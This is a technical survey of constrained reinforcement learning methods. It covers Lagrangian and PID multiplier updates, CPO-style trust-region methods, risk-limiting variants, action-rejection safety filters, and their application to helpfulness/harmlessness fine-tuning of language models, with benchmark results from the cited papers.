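Training a policy to convergence before every change in λ would take far too long, so practical algorithms update both together. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduces RCPO, an algorithm that subtracts λc from the reward at every step and trains a critic, a network that estimates future return, on this penalised reward. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier λ slowest, so the policy can nearly settle at the current λ before λ changes much.

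Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a feasible policy under certain conditions. The most demanding condition is that gradually reducing the cost must never get stuck at a policy that exceeds the budget. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that, because the multiplier changes slowly, many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

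In the main experiments on RCPO, six simulated robots had to move while keeping average motor torque below 25% of the maximum. The table shows torque and reward for PPO with no penalty, PPO with a fixed weight of 0.1, and RCPO.

| Robot | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
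| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The same fixed weight was too weak for Swimmer and Humanoid but so strong for HalfCheetah that the robot earned no reward. RCPO stayed within the limit on three of the six tasks and went slightly over it on the other three. It did badly on Walker2d, where PPO without any penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward. The comparison is also weak evidence about how RCPO compares with a well-tuned fixed weight, because the only other nonzero weights that Tessler and colleagues tried were 0.00001 and 100. Outside robotics, *Design Optimization of Nuclear Fusion Reactor through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies RCPO to keep reactor designs within operating constraints.

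PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues released alongside Safety Gym, is now the usual baseline. It runs PPO on the clipped reward objective minus λ times a matching cost objective, then adjusts λ according to each batch's average cost.

Common implementations keep this stable in two ways. They train separate critics for reward and cost, because a critic trained on r − λc would be out of date whenever λ changed. Stooke and colleagues also divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, so at λ = 4, reward has a weight of 0.2 and cost 0.8. A very large multiplier then shifts nearly all the weight to cost without causing a correspondingly large change in the network.

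The designer chooses a starting value and a step size for the multiplier instead of a fixed penalty weight. In the experiments in *CSPO*, PPO-Lagrangian was sensitive to both. A high starting value often led to overly cautious policies, while a low one could cause long periods of constraint violation. The step size affected how widely the cost oscillated.

### Why the cost oscillates

The multiplier λ depends on past excess costs, so it reacts late. It keeps rising while the policy is over budget and peaks just as the cost gets back down to the budget. The penalty is then too strong and pushes the cost well below the budget. λ falls while the cost is under budget and is at its lowest when the cost climbs back to the budget, so the cost overshoots again.

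A simplified model makes the pattern precise. Let x be the excess cost, and suppose that it falls at a rate proportional to the distance between λ and its ideal value λ\*:

dx/dt = −a(λ − λ\*) and dλ/dt = ηx

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²x/dt² = −aηx

This is the equation of a frictionless spring, so the cost oscillates around the budget forever. Real training usually has some damping. Stooke and colleagues derive the full equation, in which the curvature of the objective and the constraint determines how quickly the oscillations die out.

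They recognise the ordinary multiplier update as integral control, a method that engineers use in thermostats and cruise control. An integral controller responds to the accumulated error. Engineers commonly add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. The combination is PID control. With Δ for the latest excess cost, I for the accumulated excess and D for any increase in cost since the previous round, the multiplier becomes

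λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

The three gains K_P, K_I and K_D are chosen by the user. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method. In the spring model, the proportional term adds −aK_P dx/dt to the right-hand side, which acts as friction. The derivative term raises the penalty when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the budget. D is never negative, so the derivative term doesn't slow a fall in cost.

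Suppose the budget is 25, K_P and K_D are 0.1, K_I is 0.01, and the accumulated excess is 100. The cost then rises from 30 to 35. The integral term becomes 1.1, the proportional term adds 1 and the derivative term adds 0.5, for a multiplier of 2.6. If the cost falls to 20 in the next round, the multiplier drops to 0.55. With the integral term alone, it would have fallen only from 1.1 to 1.05.

### The PID experiments

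Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO in Safety Gym, where the ordinary multiplier made the cost oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most tasks. They ran one of the harder tasks, in which the four-legged Doggo robot had to press buttons, with cost budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200. With K_I = 0.01, the cost oscillated at every budget, and adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations while keeping reward high. These budgets were generous, though, since a budget of 200 allows violations on a fifth of all steps, eight times the usual allowance.

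They also varied K_I over several orders of magnitude on Doggo's level 2 Goal task, with a budget of 50. With proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise when K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high when it was below 0.1. They measured violations over a whole run by adding up the excess cost of every training iteration. Proportional control reduced this total in all four tasks where they measured it, when K_I was below 0.1.

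A large K_I could also remove the oscillations without a proportional term, but it reduced reward. In a 40-million-step run on the button task with K_I = 0.1, noise in the cost estimates made the multiplier swing between extremes, so the policy spent many updates learning almost nothing about reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the robot earned more reward. In another experiment on the same task, adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

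λ\* scales with the rewards, so a PID multiplier with the same gains takes longer to reach it when the rewards are larger. The multiplier can find the right value at any reward scale, but the scale changes the path it takes and the violations along the way. Tessler and colleagues' description of RCPO as independent of the reward scale therefore applies only to the final value. Stooke and colleagues corrected for the reward scale by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. On the simplest Goal task, training curves were then nearly identical with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

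Achiam (2021) recounts in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Safety Gym exposed the limits of his earlier algorithm, CPO, and led his group to improve the Lagrangian baseline instead.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

PID control makes the multiplier react faster between rounds of training, but within an episode the policy still doesn't know how much of the budget it has used. A robot that has already hit two vases behaves just like one that has hit none. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add this information to the state. The agent observes a number z, which starts at the budget d and changes after each step according to

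z ← (z − c)/γ

Here γ is the discount factor for costs. Without discounting, z is the remaining budget. The agent receives its normal reward while z is at least zero. Once z is negative, it receives a large fixed penalty at every step instead.

The constraint now applies to every episode instead of to the average. Suppose the delivery robot makes ten trips a day, each trip can add at most one violation, and the budget is two violations per day. The robot can take the high-reward route A until it has committed two violations, then switch to route C, which never causes any. An ordinary Lagrangian policy can't make that switch because its input doesn't include how many violations are left in the budget.

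The modified task is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any standard algorithm can solve it, and there is no multiplier to oscillate. Sootla and colleagues implement the change as a wrapper around the environment and apply it to PPO and several other algorithms, including two that learn a model. Because the budget is the starting value of z, a policy trained with one budget can also work with others. Training with random starting budgets produces a single policy for a range of budgets.

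Sauté RL is still a penalty method, so its limit on every episode is exact only if the penalty is infinite. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows. With any finite penalty, a large enough reward could make it worthwhile to exceed the limit, and an imperfectly trained policy could do so by mistake.

### Faster correction in 2026

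The method in *CSPO* keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a temporary boost whenever the policy is over budget. The effective multiplier is

λ + αw·max(0, J_c(π) − d)

where α is a setting between 0 and 1. The factor w is one divided by the squared slope of the cost with respect to the network's parameters. If the cost barely responds to changes in the network, w is large and the correction is strong. If the cost responds sharply, w is small, which prevents overshoot. The boost disappears once the policy is feasible, so the solution of the constrained problem stays the same.

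*CSPO* measures how many epochs of 20,000 steps a policy needs to get back within the budget of 25 after exceeding it. The table gives this recovery time for four of the nine tasks, along with the final return and, in brackets, the final cost. Each result comes from five runs.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 21.8 (22.0), 7.1 epochs | 6.4 (25.1), 6.5 epochs | 23.8 (23.7), 3.1 epochs |
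| Car Goal | 27.7 (26.8), 7.2 epochs | 6.2 (24.6), 6.1 epochs | 27.1 (24.0), 4.2 epochs |
| Ant | 3,134 (24.3), 14.0 epochs | 3,190 (25.3), 8.9 epochs | 3,232 (24.5), 5.2 epochs |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 (24.6), 26.3 epochs | 2,798 (24.2), 9.3 epochs | 2,008 (15.5), 8.2 epochs |

CSPO recovered faster than both older methods on all nine tasks. It didn't always achieve the highest return, and on HalfCheetah it left much of the budget unused. PID control also recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on these four tasks, but its returns on the two navigation tasks were very low. PID control has three gains to set, and unsuitable values might explain why these results differ from those of Stooke and colleagues.

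CSPO's speed seems to come more from the boost than from scaling it by the slope. APPO, an older algorithm that adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian without this scaling, took 4.1 epochs on Point Goal and was faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. But CSPO had the higher average return on all nine tasks. The setting α still needed to be 0.3 for navigation tasks and 0.85 for running tasks, and a version that adjusted α automatically did not consistently get higher returns.

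In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) address the same problem in off-policy algorithms, which reuse stored experience from earlier policies. They suggest that the oscillation has two causes. The multiplier falls once the policy satisfies the constraints, so maximising reward leads it to violate them again. The critics have also been trained on little data from the safe region, so their estimates there are poor.

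During each policy update, the method tries a few dozen small random changes to the proposed action and uses the cost critic to check whether any of them lowers the predicted excess. If one does, the method trains the policy towards that action, weighted by a second multiplier. This multiplier never decreases, so the correction applies at full weight if the policy violates the constraint again. The method changes only training, and the robot always executes the policy's own action.

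The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five policies trained per method on each task and 100 test episodes per policy. On the Walker2d running task, the Lagrangian version of SAC, a standard off-policy algorithm, earned a reward of 921 with a safety cost of 27.1, while the SGPC version earned 2,831 with a cost of 1.5. On the level 1 Car Goal task, SGPC reduced the cost from 25.9 to 13.0 but also reduced the reward from 34.8 to 31.8. A correction that never weakens reduces violations partly by keeping the cost lower than the limit requires.

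Individual episodes can still exceed the cost limit of 25. On the level 1 Point Goal task, SGPC with SAC had an average cost of 12.6 with a standard deviation of 16.7, which is possible only if some episodes went over the limit.

### The same update in language models

Developers of language models face a similar conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of responses separately on each quality. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They then fine-tuned a language model on reward minus λ times cost, raising λ whenever the average cost was above the limit. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%. The limit again applies to an average, so very safe answers to some prompts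 can offset harmful answers to others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore penalises violations prompt by prompt. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids alternating between updates to the model and to λ. Fine-tuning of this kind also penalises departures from the original model, which gives an explicit formula for the best model at any given λ. This makes it possible to calculate the best λ first and fine-tune the model only once.

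## Policy updates that keep the constraint in view

The Lagrangian method corrects a policy only after it has exceeded the cost limit. Another family of algorithms predicts the cost of each new policy before adopting it, and looks for the best policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known of these, CPO, in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They wanted every policy during training, not just the final one, to stay close to the limit or below it.

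### How CPO updates a policy

CPO has to apply the constraint to the next policy using only data from the current one. It therefore uses predictions that are accurate for small policy changes, and keeps the changes small. It builds on TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a predecessor of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. Each CPO update has seven steps.

1. CPO runs the current policy π_k for a batch of episodes and measures its average cost, J_c(π_k). It also estimates each action's advantage over the policy's average, separately for reward and for cost.
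2. It predicts the cost of a candidate policy as J_c(π_k) plus 1/(1 − γ) times the candidate's average cost advantage in the states that π_k visited. It predicts the reward in the same way.
3. It replaces both predictions with linear approximations. If x is the change in the network's parameters, the gain in reward is proportional to g·x and the new cost is J_c(π_k) + b·x, where g and b are gradients.
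4. It limits the average KL divergence between the new policy and the old one to δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For small changes it is about ½xᵀHx, where the matrix H describes how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. The policies within this limit form the trust region.
5. It finds the x that maximises g·x while keeping the predicted cost within the budget and the policy inside the trust region. The solution has the form x = sH⁻¹(g − λb), where λ is a multiplier on cost and s sets the length of the step. With one constraint, an exact formula gives both. H is too large to invert for a neural network, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with an iterative method.
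6. It checks the proposed step against the original predictions from step 2 and the KL limit. If the step fails, CPO shortens it and checks again.
7. If no policy in the trust region has a predicted cost within the budget, CPO ignores reward and takes a recovery step. It moves in the direction −H⁻¹b, which lowers the predicted cost fastest, as far as the trust region allows.

CPO calculates λ from scratch at every update, whereas the Lagrangian method carries it over from the previous round.

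In the three-route example, suppose the delivery robot starts with probability q = 0.1 of taking route A and otherwise takes route B, and δ is 0.01. The trust region lets q rise to about 0.14, then 0.19, then just under 0.25. It would allow 0.31 on the next update, but CPO stops at 0.25, where the expected cost equals the budget of 0.2, and stays there. The Lagrangian method kept switching between A and B in the same example. If the robot starts at q = 0.5, every policy in the trust region is over budget. CPO then takes three recovery steps, which lower q to about 0.29, and its fourth update reaches 0.25.

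### What the violation bound guarantees

CPO's predictions are exact in that example because each trip involves only one decision. In a longer task, a new policy also visits different states, which the predictions ignore. Achiam and colleagues prove that this error can raise the cost only so far:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage measured against the old policy, so it reflects the state where the update changes expected cost the most.

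With a discount factor of 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01, the allowed excess is about 1,400ε. But if each step costs at most 1, no policy's discounted cost can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches about 0.07.

A modest change in behaviour is enough to reach that value. Suppose the riskiest action in some state brings one more violation than the safest. A KL divergence of 0.01 in that state can shift up to 7% of the probability between the two, and a shift that large makes ε 0.07 and the allowed excess 99. For comparison, Safety Gym's limit of 25 violations in 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted cost of roughly 2.5. Because the KL limit applies to the average over states, the policy can change more than this in a single state.

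A smaller trust region would make the bound useful. If the KL divergence were at most 0.0001 in every state, the allowed excess in this example would fall to about 1, but each step would be about ten times shorter. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably satisfies the constraint every time, by adding to the predicted cost a safety margin that grows with the KL divergence. They didn't use it because its steps would be too small when the discount factor is close to 1. Both guarantees assume that costs and advantages are known exactly, but CPO estimates them from samples.

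### The 2017 experiments

The case for CPO therefore rests mainly on experiments. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe region, and to collect apples while avoiding bombs. They compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same kind of trust-region updates.

CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it near there. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit, but its cost often rose above the limit or fell well below it during training. For example, when a four-legged robot learned to run at around iteration 350, its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed penalties were also hard to set. On the four-legged robot's circle task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight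 of 5 the policy never learned to earn reward.

In most of these experiments, Achiam and colleagues gave CPO an extra safety margin. They trained a model to predict whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and added the predicted probability to the cost. This offset almost all of CPO's approximation error, although CPO nearly met the limit without it.

### The Safety Gym comparison

Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, obtained the opposite result. They trained five algorithms on the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks, with a budget of 25 and three random seeds per task. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged Doggo for 100 million.

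To average over tasks, they divided each algorithm's results by those of PPO, which ignores costs. In the table, "excess cost" is how far the final policy's cost exceeds 25, and the cost rate covers all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
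| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO removed only about two fifths of PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed at least 97% but earned far less reward than CPO. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below any policy that meets it, so by their rule the Lagrangian methods clearly did better. Neither approach worked on the Doggo tasks, where CPO's excess cost was slightly higher than PPO's and the Lagrangian methods earned at most about 5% of PPO's return.

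Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors, and infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. This is plausible because CPO has no way to correct a persistent error. If every update produces a policy that costs 10 more than predicted, a target of 25 gives a measured cost of 35, and the next update, with the same target, gives 35 again. A Lagrangian multiplier would keep rising as long as the measured cost stayed above 25, whatever the source of the error.

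However, the benchmark doesn't establish this explanation. Ray and colleagues left out the learned safety margin that had compensated for CPO's errors in 2017, and they didn't test its effect. They also tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warn that the results may not show any of them at its best.

### Changing the projection, the computation or the trust region

Later algorithms keep CPO's aim but change parts of its update. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) introduces PCPO, which first takes a full TRPO step to increase reward. If the new policy is over budget, PCPO then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the budget. It can measure distance by KL divergence or by ordinary distance between parameters, and the better choice depends on the task. *CSPO* describes PCPO as a simpler update that enforces feasibility only after the reward step.

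PCPO needs no separate recovery step, but the trust region doesn't limit its projection. If the delivery robot starts at q = 0.5, PCPO raises q to 0.57 and then moves it straight to 0.25. The KL divergence between the old and new policies is about 0.13, or 13 times the limit. This works for the robot because the linear predictions are exact. With a neural network, they may be badly wrong that far from the current policy.

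CPO and PCPO both need calculations with the large matrix H. FOCOPS, from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), avoids them by first finding the best action probabilities without considering the network. It multiplies each action's current probability by exp((A_r − λA_c)/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A_r and A_c are the action's reward and cost advantages, and τ controls how far the policy moves. FOCOPS then trains the network towards these probabilities with ordinary gradient steps.

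*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) keeps PCPO's two stages but carries out both with ordinary gradient steps. An earlier paper on this method, *CUP* (2022), also derives tighter bounds than CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS, whose bounds grow with 1/(1 − γ)².

The simplest of these algorithms comes from *CRPO* (2020). If the measured cost is acceptable, CRPO takes a step to increase reward. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce cost, so there is no multiplier to tune. The paper proves that after T updates, both the lost reward and the constraint violation are at most proportional to 1/√T. A Lagrangian method's violation bound shrinks only as T^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many updates, compared with 100 times as many for CRPO.

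C-TRPO, from *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), adds a term to the trust region's KL divergence that becomes infinite as a policy approaches the budget, so the trust region contains only safe policies. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the logarithm as one option for this term. IPO also uses a logarithm, but in the objective, where it permanently discourages policies near the budget. In C-TRPO, the term affects only the size and direction of each step, so the policy can keep approaching the budget.

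If C-TRPO could solve its update exactly and started from a safe policy, it would never violate the constraint. In practice it has to estimate the divergence, so a policy can still violate the constraint. C-TRPO then minimises cost until the policy is safe again. When training starts from an unsafe policy, C-TRPO can get stuck at the boundary of the safe region.

### Later comparisons

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared seven constrained algorithms on tasks with robots that included arms, walkers and a drone. All seven were built on TRPO and used networks of the same size, which makes the comparison fairer than one between separately developed programs. The Lagrangian methods generally had the lowest costs. CPO and PCPO earned rewards close to those of unconstrained TRPO but struggled to learn safe behaviour on more complex robots. These results match the 2019 pattern.

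PCPO's projection made the drone much safer but reduced its reward. On other robots, it often led to slightly higher costs than CPO. On a six-joint arm, it reduced reward without improving safety.

Zhao and colleagues set the cost target to zero, and none of the algorithms reliably met it. With a zero target, a Lagrangian multiplier can never fall, which may partly explain why the Lagrangian methods earned little reward on the robot arms.

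### Updates that increase reward and reduce risk

CPO sacrifices reward only when its predicted cost reaches the budget. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) instead presents CCPO, an algorithm designed to make every update both increase reward and reduce risk. CCPO trains a critic to estimate the risk of future violations. In the simplest version, a first violation t steps ahead contributes γ^t to the risk, so a policy that never causes a violation has a risk of zero.

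CCPO calculates one direction that increases reward and another that reduces risk. The two conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Suppose the reward direction is (3, 0) and the risk-reducing direction is (−1, 1). Their sum, (2, 1), would increase both reward and risk. CCPO removes from each direction the part that opposes the other, which leaves (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 1). Any mixture of these with positive weights improves both objectives, and the set of such mixtures is the cone in the paper's title.

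Hao and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step inside the cone always increases reward and reduces risk, but the proof assumes exact gradients. If the original directions are almost opposite, the projected ones nearly vanish, and CCPO follows only the risk-reducing direction. CCPO also has no budget, so a designer can't use it to hold violations at a chosen level above zero.

CCPO was tested on four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with five random seeds. The table gives the episode violation rate and the return for six of the algorithms, averaged over the last tenth of training.

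| Algorithm | Point | Car | Doggo | Racecar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 50.2%, 22.4 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 26.1%, 17.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.5%, 19.3 | 48.5%, 25.8 | 3.3%, 21.9 | 17.6%, 3.3 |
| FOCOPS | 61.8%, 9.2 | 62.4%, 13.1 | 7.8%, 9.9 | 8.1%, 1.9 |
| CUP | 41.1%, 21.0 | 16.5%, −1.4 | 2.1%, 17.5 | 15.2%, 4.0 |
| P3O | 17.4%, 6.8 | 12.6%, 7.8 | 1.8%, 18.2 | 7.3%, 0.6 |
| CCPO | 4.9%, 23.7 | 0.5%, 28.6 | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.5%, 13.9 |

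CCPO had the lowest violation rate of the six on every task and the highest return on two. But violation rate is a measure that favours CCPO, because the other five algorithms are designed to limit average cost, not the share of episodes with a violation. Among those five, newer methods didn't consistently improve on CPO. On the Point and Doggo tasks, for example, FOCOPS had a higher violation rate and a lower return than CPO. The gap between CPO and PPO-Lagrangian was also much smaller than in 2019, with similar violation rates on the Point and Car tasks.

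### Limits on the probability of a high cost

Canary, the algorithm in Tangri and Calliess's *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), adapts CPO's update to limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold. Simply running CPO with a cost of 1 for each episode that exceeds the threshold and 0 for the rest would give very noisy estimates when the limit is low. If the limit is 2%, for example, a policy at the limit will exceed the threshold in only about one episode in a batch of 50.

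Canary uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, which it can estimate from all the episodes. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of a cost at least k above the mean by σ²/(σ² + k²), whatever the distribution. A 2% limit therefore requires a mean at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. If the threshold is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, the mean can be at most 30. If costs followed a normal distribution, a mean of about 79 would be low enough.

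Tangri and Calliess ran each method 30 times on three tasks with a 2% limit. The baselines included CPO with the 0-or-1 cost and CVaR-CPO, which limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. The table gives the probability of exceeding the threshold and the return, averaged over the second half of training.

| Task | Canary | CPO | CVaR-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a battery | 0.2%, 81 | 3.0%, 203 | 3.8%, 123 |
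| Point robot among hazards | 1.1%, 4.0 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 1.5%, 6.4 |
| Grid with icy squares | 1.6%, 0.67 | 4.1%, 0.96 | 2.0%, 0.93 |

Canary met the limit in every run on the battery task and in 87% of runs on the other two. CVaR-CPO was just as reliable on the Point task. Canary's caution reduced its return, which was the lowest of the three methods on every task. On the first two tasks, none of its runs fully satisfied the Cantelli condition. Most still met the 2% limit because the inequality allows for much worse distributions than the actual ones.

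Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's violation bound to their constraint, but the bound still contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². Their experiments didn't discount costs (γ = 1), which makes the bound infinite.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) also targets high-cost episodes, but uses a Lagrangian method instead of a trust region. Its agent, UCP, applies the multiplier only to the part of each episode's cost above the budget, so a low-cost episode can't offset a high-cost one. Like Sauté RL, UCP includes the running cost in the state and can work with different budgets after a single training run.

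They compared UCP with simpler versions of the same agent on the level 1 Car Goal task, with a budget of 25.

| Version | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |
| Limit on average cost, running cost in the state | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
| Limit on average cost, no running cost in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |

Penalising only the excess reduced the share of episodes over budget from 36.4% to 9.4%, with little loss of reward. But the simplest version did best when the only requirement was that average cost stay below 25. UCP outperformed every baseline on all sixteen navigation tasks in the study. Some of that lead probably comes from features that all three versions share, such as a critic that learns the whole distribution of costs instead of just the average.

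## Rejecting unsafe actions one at a time

CPO and the Lagrangian methods change the policy, whereas a rejection method can leave it unchanged and check each action just before the robot executes it. This works with any policy that can produce a new action on request, even if its developers never considered the constraint.

### Draw, test, redraw

At each step, the system draws an action from the policy and applies a safety test. If the action passes, the robot executes it. If it fails, the system discards it and draws again from the same policy. A failed draw uses computing time but does not affect the environment.

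Let π(a) be the probability that the policy draws action a in the current state, and let p be the acceptance rate, the total probability of all the safe actions. The robot executes a safe action a on draw n if the first n − 1 draws fail and the next one is a. This has probability (1 − p)^(n−1) π(a). Adding up over all n gives

π(a) × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = π(a)/p

for every safe action, and zero for every unsafe one. The accepted actions therefore follow the original policy, restricted to the safe set and rescaled. If one safe action was twice as likely as another before the test, it still is afterwards.

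Suppose the delivery robot's policy takes route A on 70% of trips, B on 20% and C on 10%, and the test blocks any route with an expected cost above 0.2. The test blocks only A, so the acceptance rate is 0.3. The robot now takes B on two thirds of trips and C on one third, for an average reward of 7. Always taking B would earn 8 within the same limit, but rejection doesn't move trips from C to B because the test doesn't measure reward.

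The system always makes a first draw, and with probability 1 − p it has to start again, so the expected number of draws, N, satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. The delivery robot needs 3.3 draws on average, but would need 100 if only 1% of draws were safe.

A robot has limited time to act, so real systems stop after some number of draws, B. If each draw has probability p of being safe, the chance that all B fail is (1 − p)^B. With p = 0.01 and B = 100, this is about 37%, even though finding a safe action takes 100 draws on average. Getting the chance below 1% takes 459 draws.

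Failures also add up over an episode. If half of all draws are safe and the system allows ten draws per step, all ten are unsafe on about one step in 1,024. An episode of 1,000 steps then has a 62% chance of including at least one such step, so even a filter with a high acceptance rate needs a fallback.

### SQRL: learning the test

In the delivery example, the designer knows the expected cost of each route. For a walking robot, it is easy to recognise a fall but hard to specify which motor commands will lead to one. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, therefore learn the test from experience. Their algorithm, SQRL, trains a safety critic to estimate the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure, with later failures discounted. The critic's training target is 1 in a failure state and, in any other state, a discount factor times the critic's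 estimate for the next state and action. An action fails the test if its estimated risk is above a threshold ε.

SQRL has two training phases. In pre-training, the agent learns an easier version of the task in a setting where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator, and the critic learns from those failures. In fine-tuning, the agent learns the real task while the critic filters its actions. The critic learns mainly from episodes in which the filter was on. Without the filter, a poorly trained early policy often fails soon after a harmless action, and the critic would learn to rate that action as dangerous.

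At each fine-tuning step, SQRL draws several actions at once and removes those that fail the safety check. It then chooses among the rest, favouring actions that are more probable under the policy. This counts the policy's probabilities twice, because the candidates were already drawn from the policy. Choosing uniformly at random would give the same distribution as redrawing one action at a time until one passes. SQRL also adds a Lagrangian penalty on estimated risk to the policy's objective, so the policy learns to propose fewer unsafe actions.

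Discounting limits how far ahead the filter works. By default, the discount factor is 0.7 and ε is 0.1. A failure that is certain to occur seven steps ahead contributes 0.7^7, or about 0.08, which is below ε, so the action passes. The filter blocks an action only when failure is at most six steps away. This is enough only if the robot can still recover at that point.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below ε, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, and the pre-training data must cover every state and action that comes up in fine-tuning. Any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with a probability above ε. Every safe state must also offer an action that can lead to another safe state. This last assumption rules out states from which failure is unavoidable, such as when a car is sliding towards a wall and no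 steering command can prevent the crash. Real tasks can contain such states, and shortly before the crash even a perfect critic would reject every candidate action.

The experiments were all in simulation and did not rely on these assumptions. In a navigation task with random disturbances, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer path around them. A four-legged robot that had learned to move at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4 metres per second without falling. A robot hand with 24 joints had to turn a cube 50% farther than in pre-training without dropping it.

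During fine-tuning, SQRL's agent fell into the lava in about 1% of episodes. The four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as with SAC, the same learning algorithm without a filter. SQRL also dropped the cube less often than any other method tested, including CPO with the same pre-training, but SAC turned the cube more successfully. These failure rates exclude pre-training, which has to include failures for the critic to learn from.

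The threshold ε gave some control over risk. With ε = 0.05, the navigating agent took the long way round the lava, and with ε = 0.2 it crossed the bridge. But ε caps the estimated risk of each action separately, so taking less risk on one action doesn't let the agent exceed the cap on a later one.

### When every candidate fails

If no candidate passes, SQRL executes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, this was usually an action that steadied the robot but left it little chance of earning more reward in that episode. The rule always produces an action, but that action's estimated risk may still be far above the threshold. Drawing more candidates may not help much if the policy strongly favours dangerous actions.

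Another option is to hand control to a separate safe controller. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) does this for robot arms that receive safety constraints as written instructions. A critic estimates how close the robot would come to failure if it executed the proposed action and a safety policy, trained only to avoid failure, then took over. If the proposal fails this test, the filter samples several actions from the safety policy and several small random variations of the proposal. It then executes the passing action closest to the proposal. Tabbara and colleagues found that this worked better overall than executing the safety policy's first sample.

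A handover has to come early enough for the controller to succeed. For example, most of Recovery RL's violations on the block task came after the handover.

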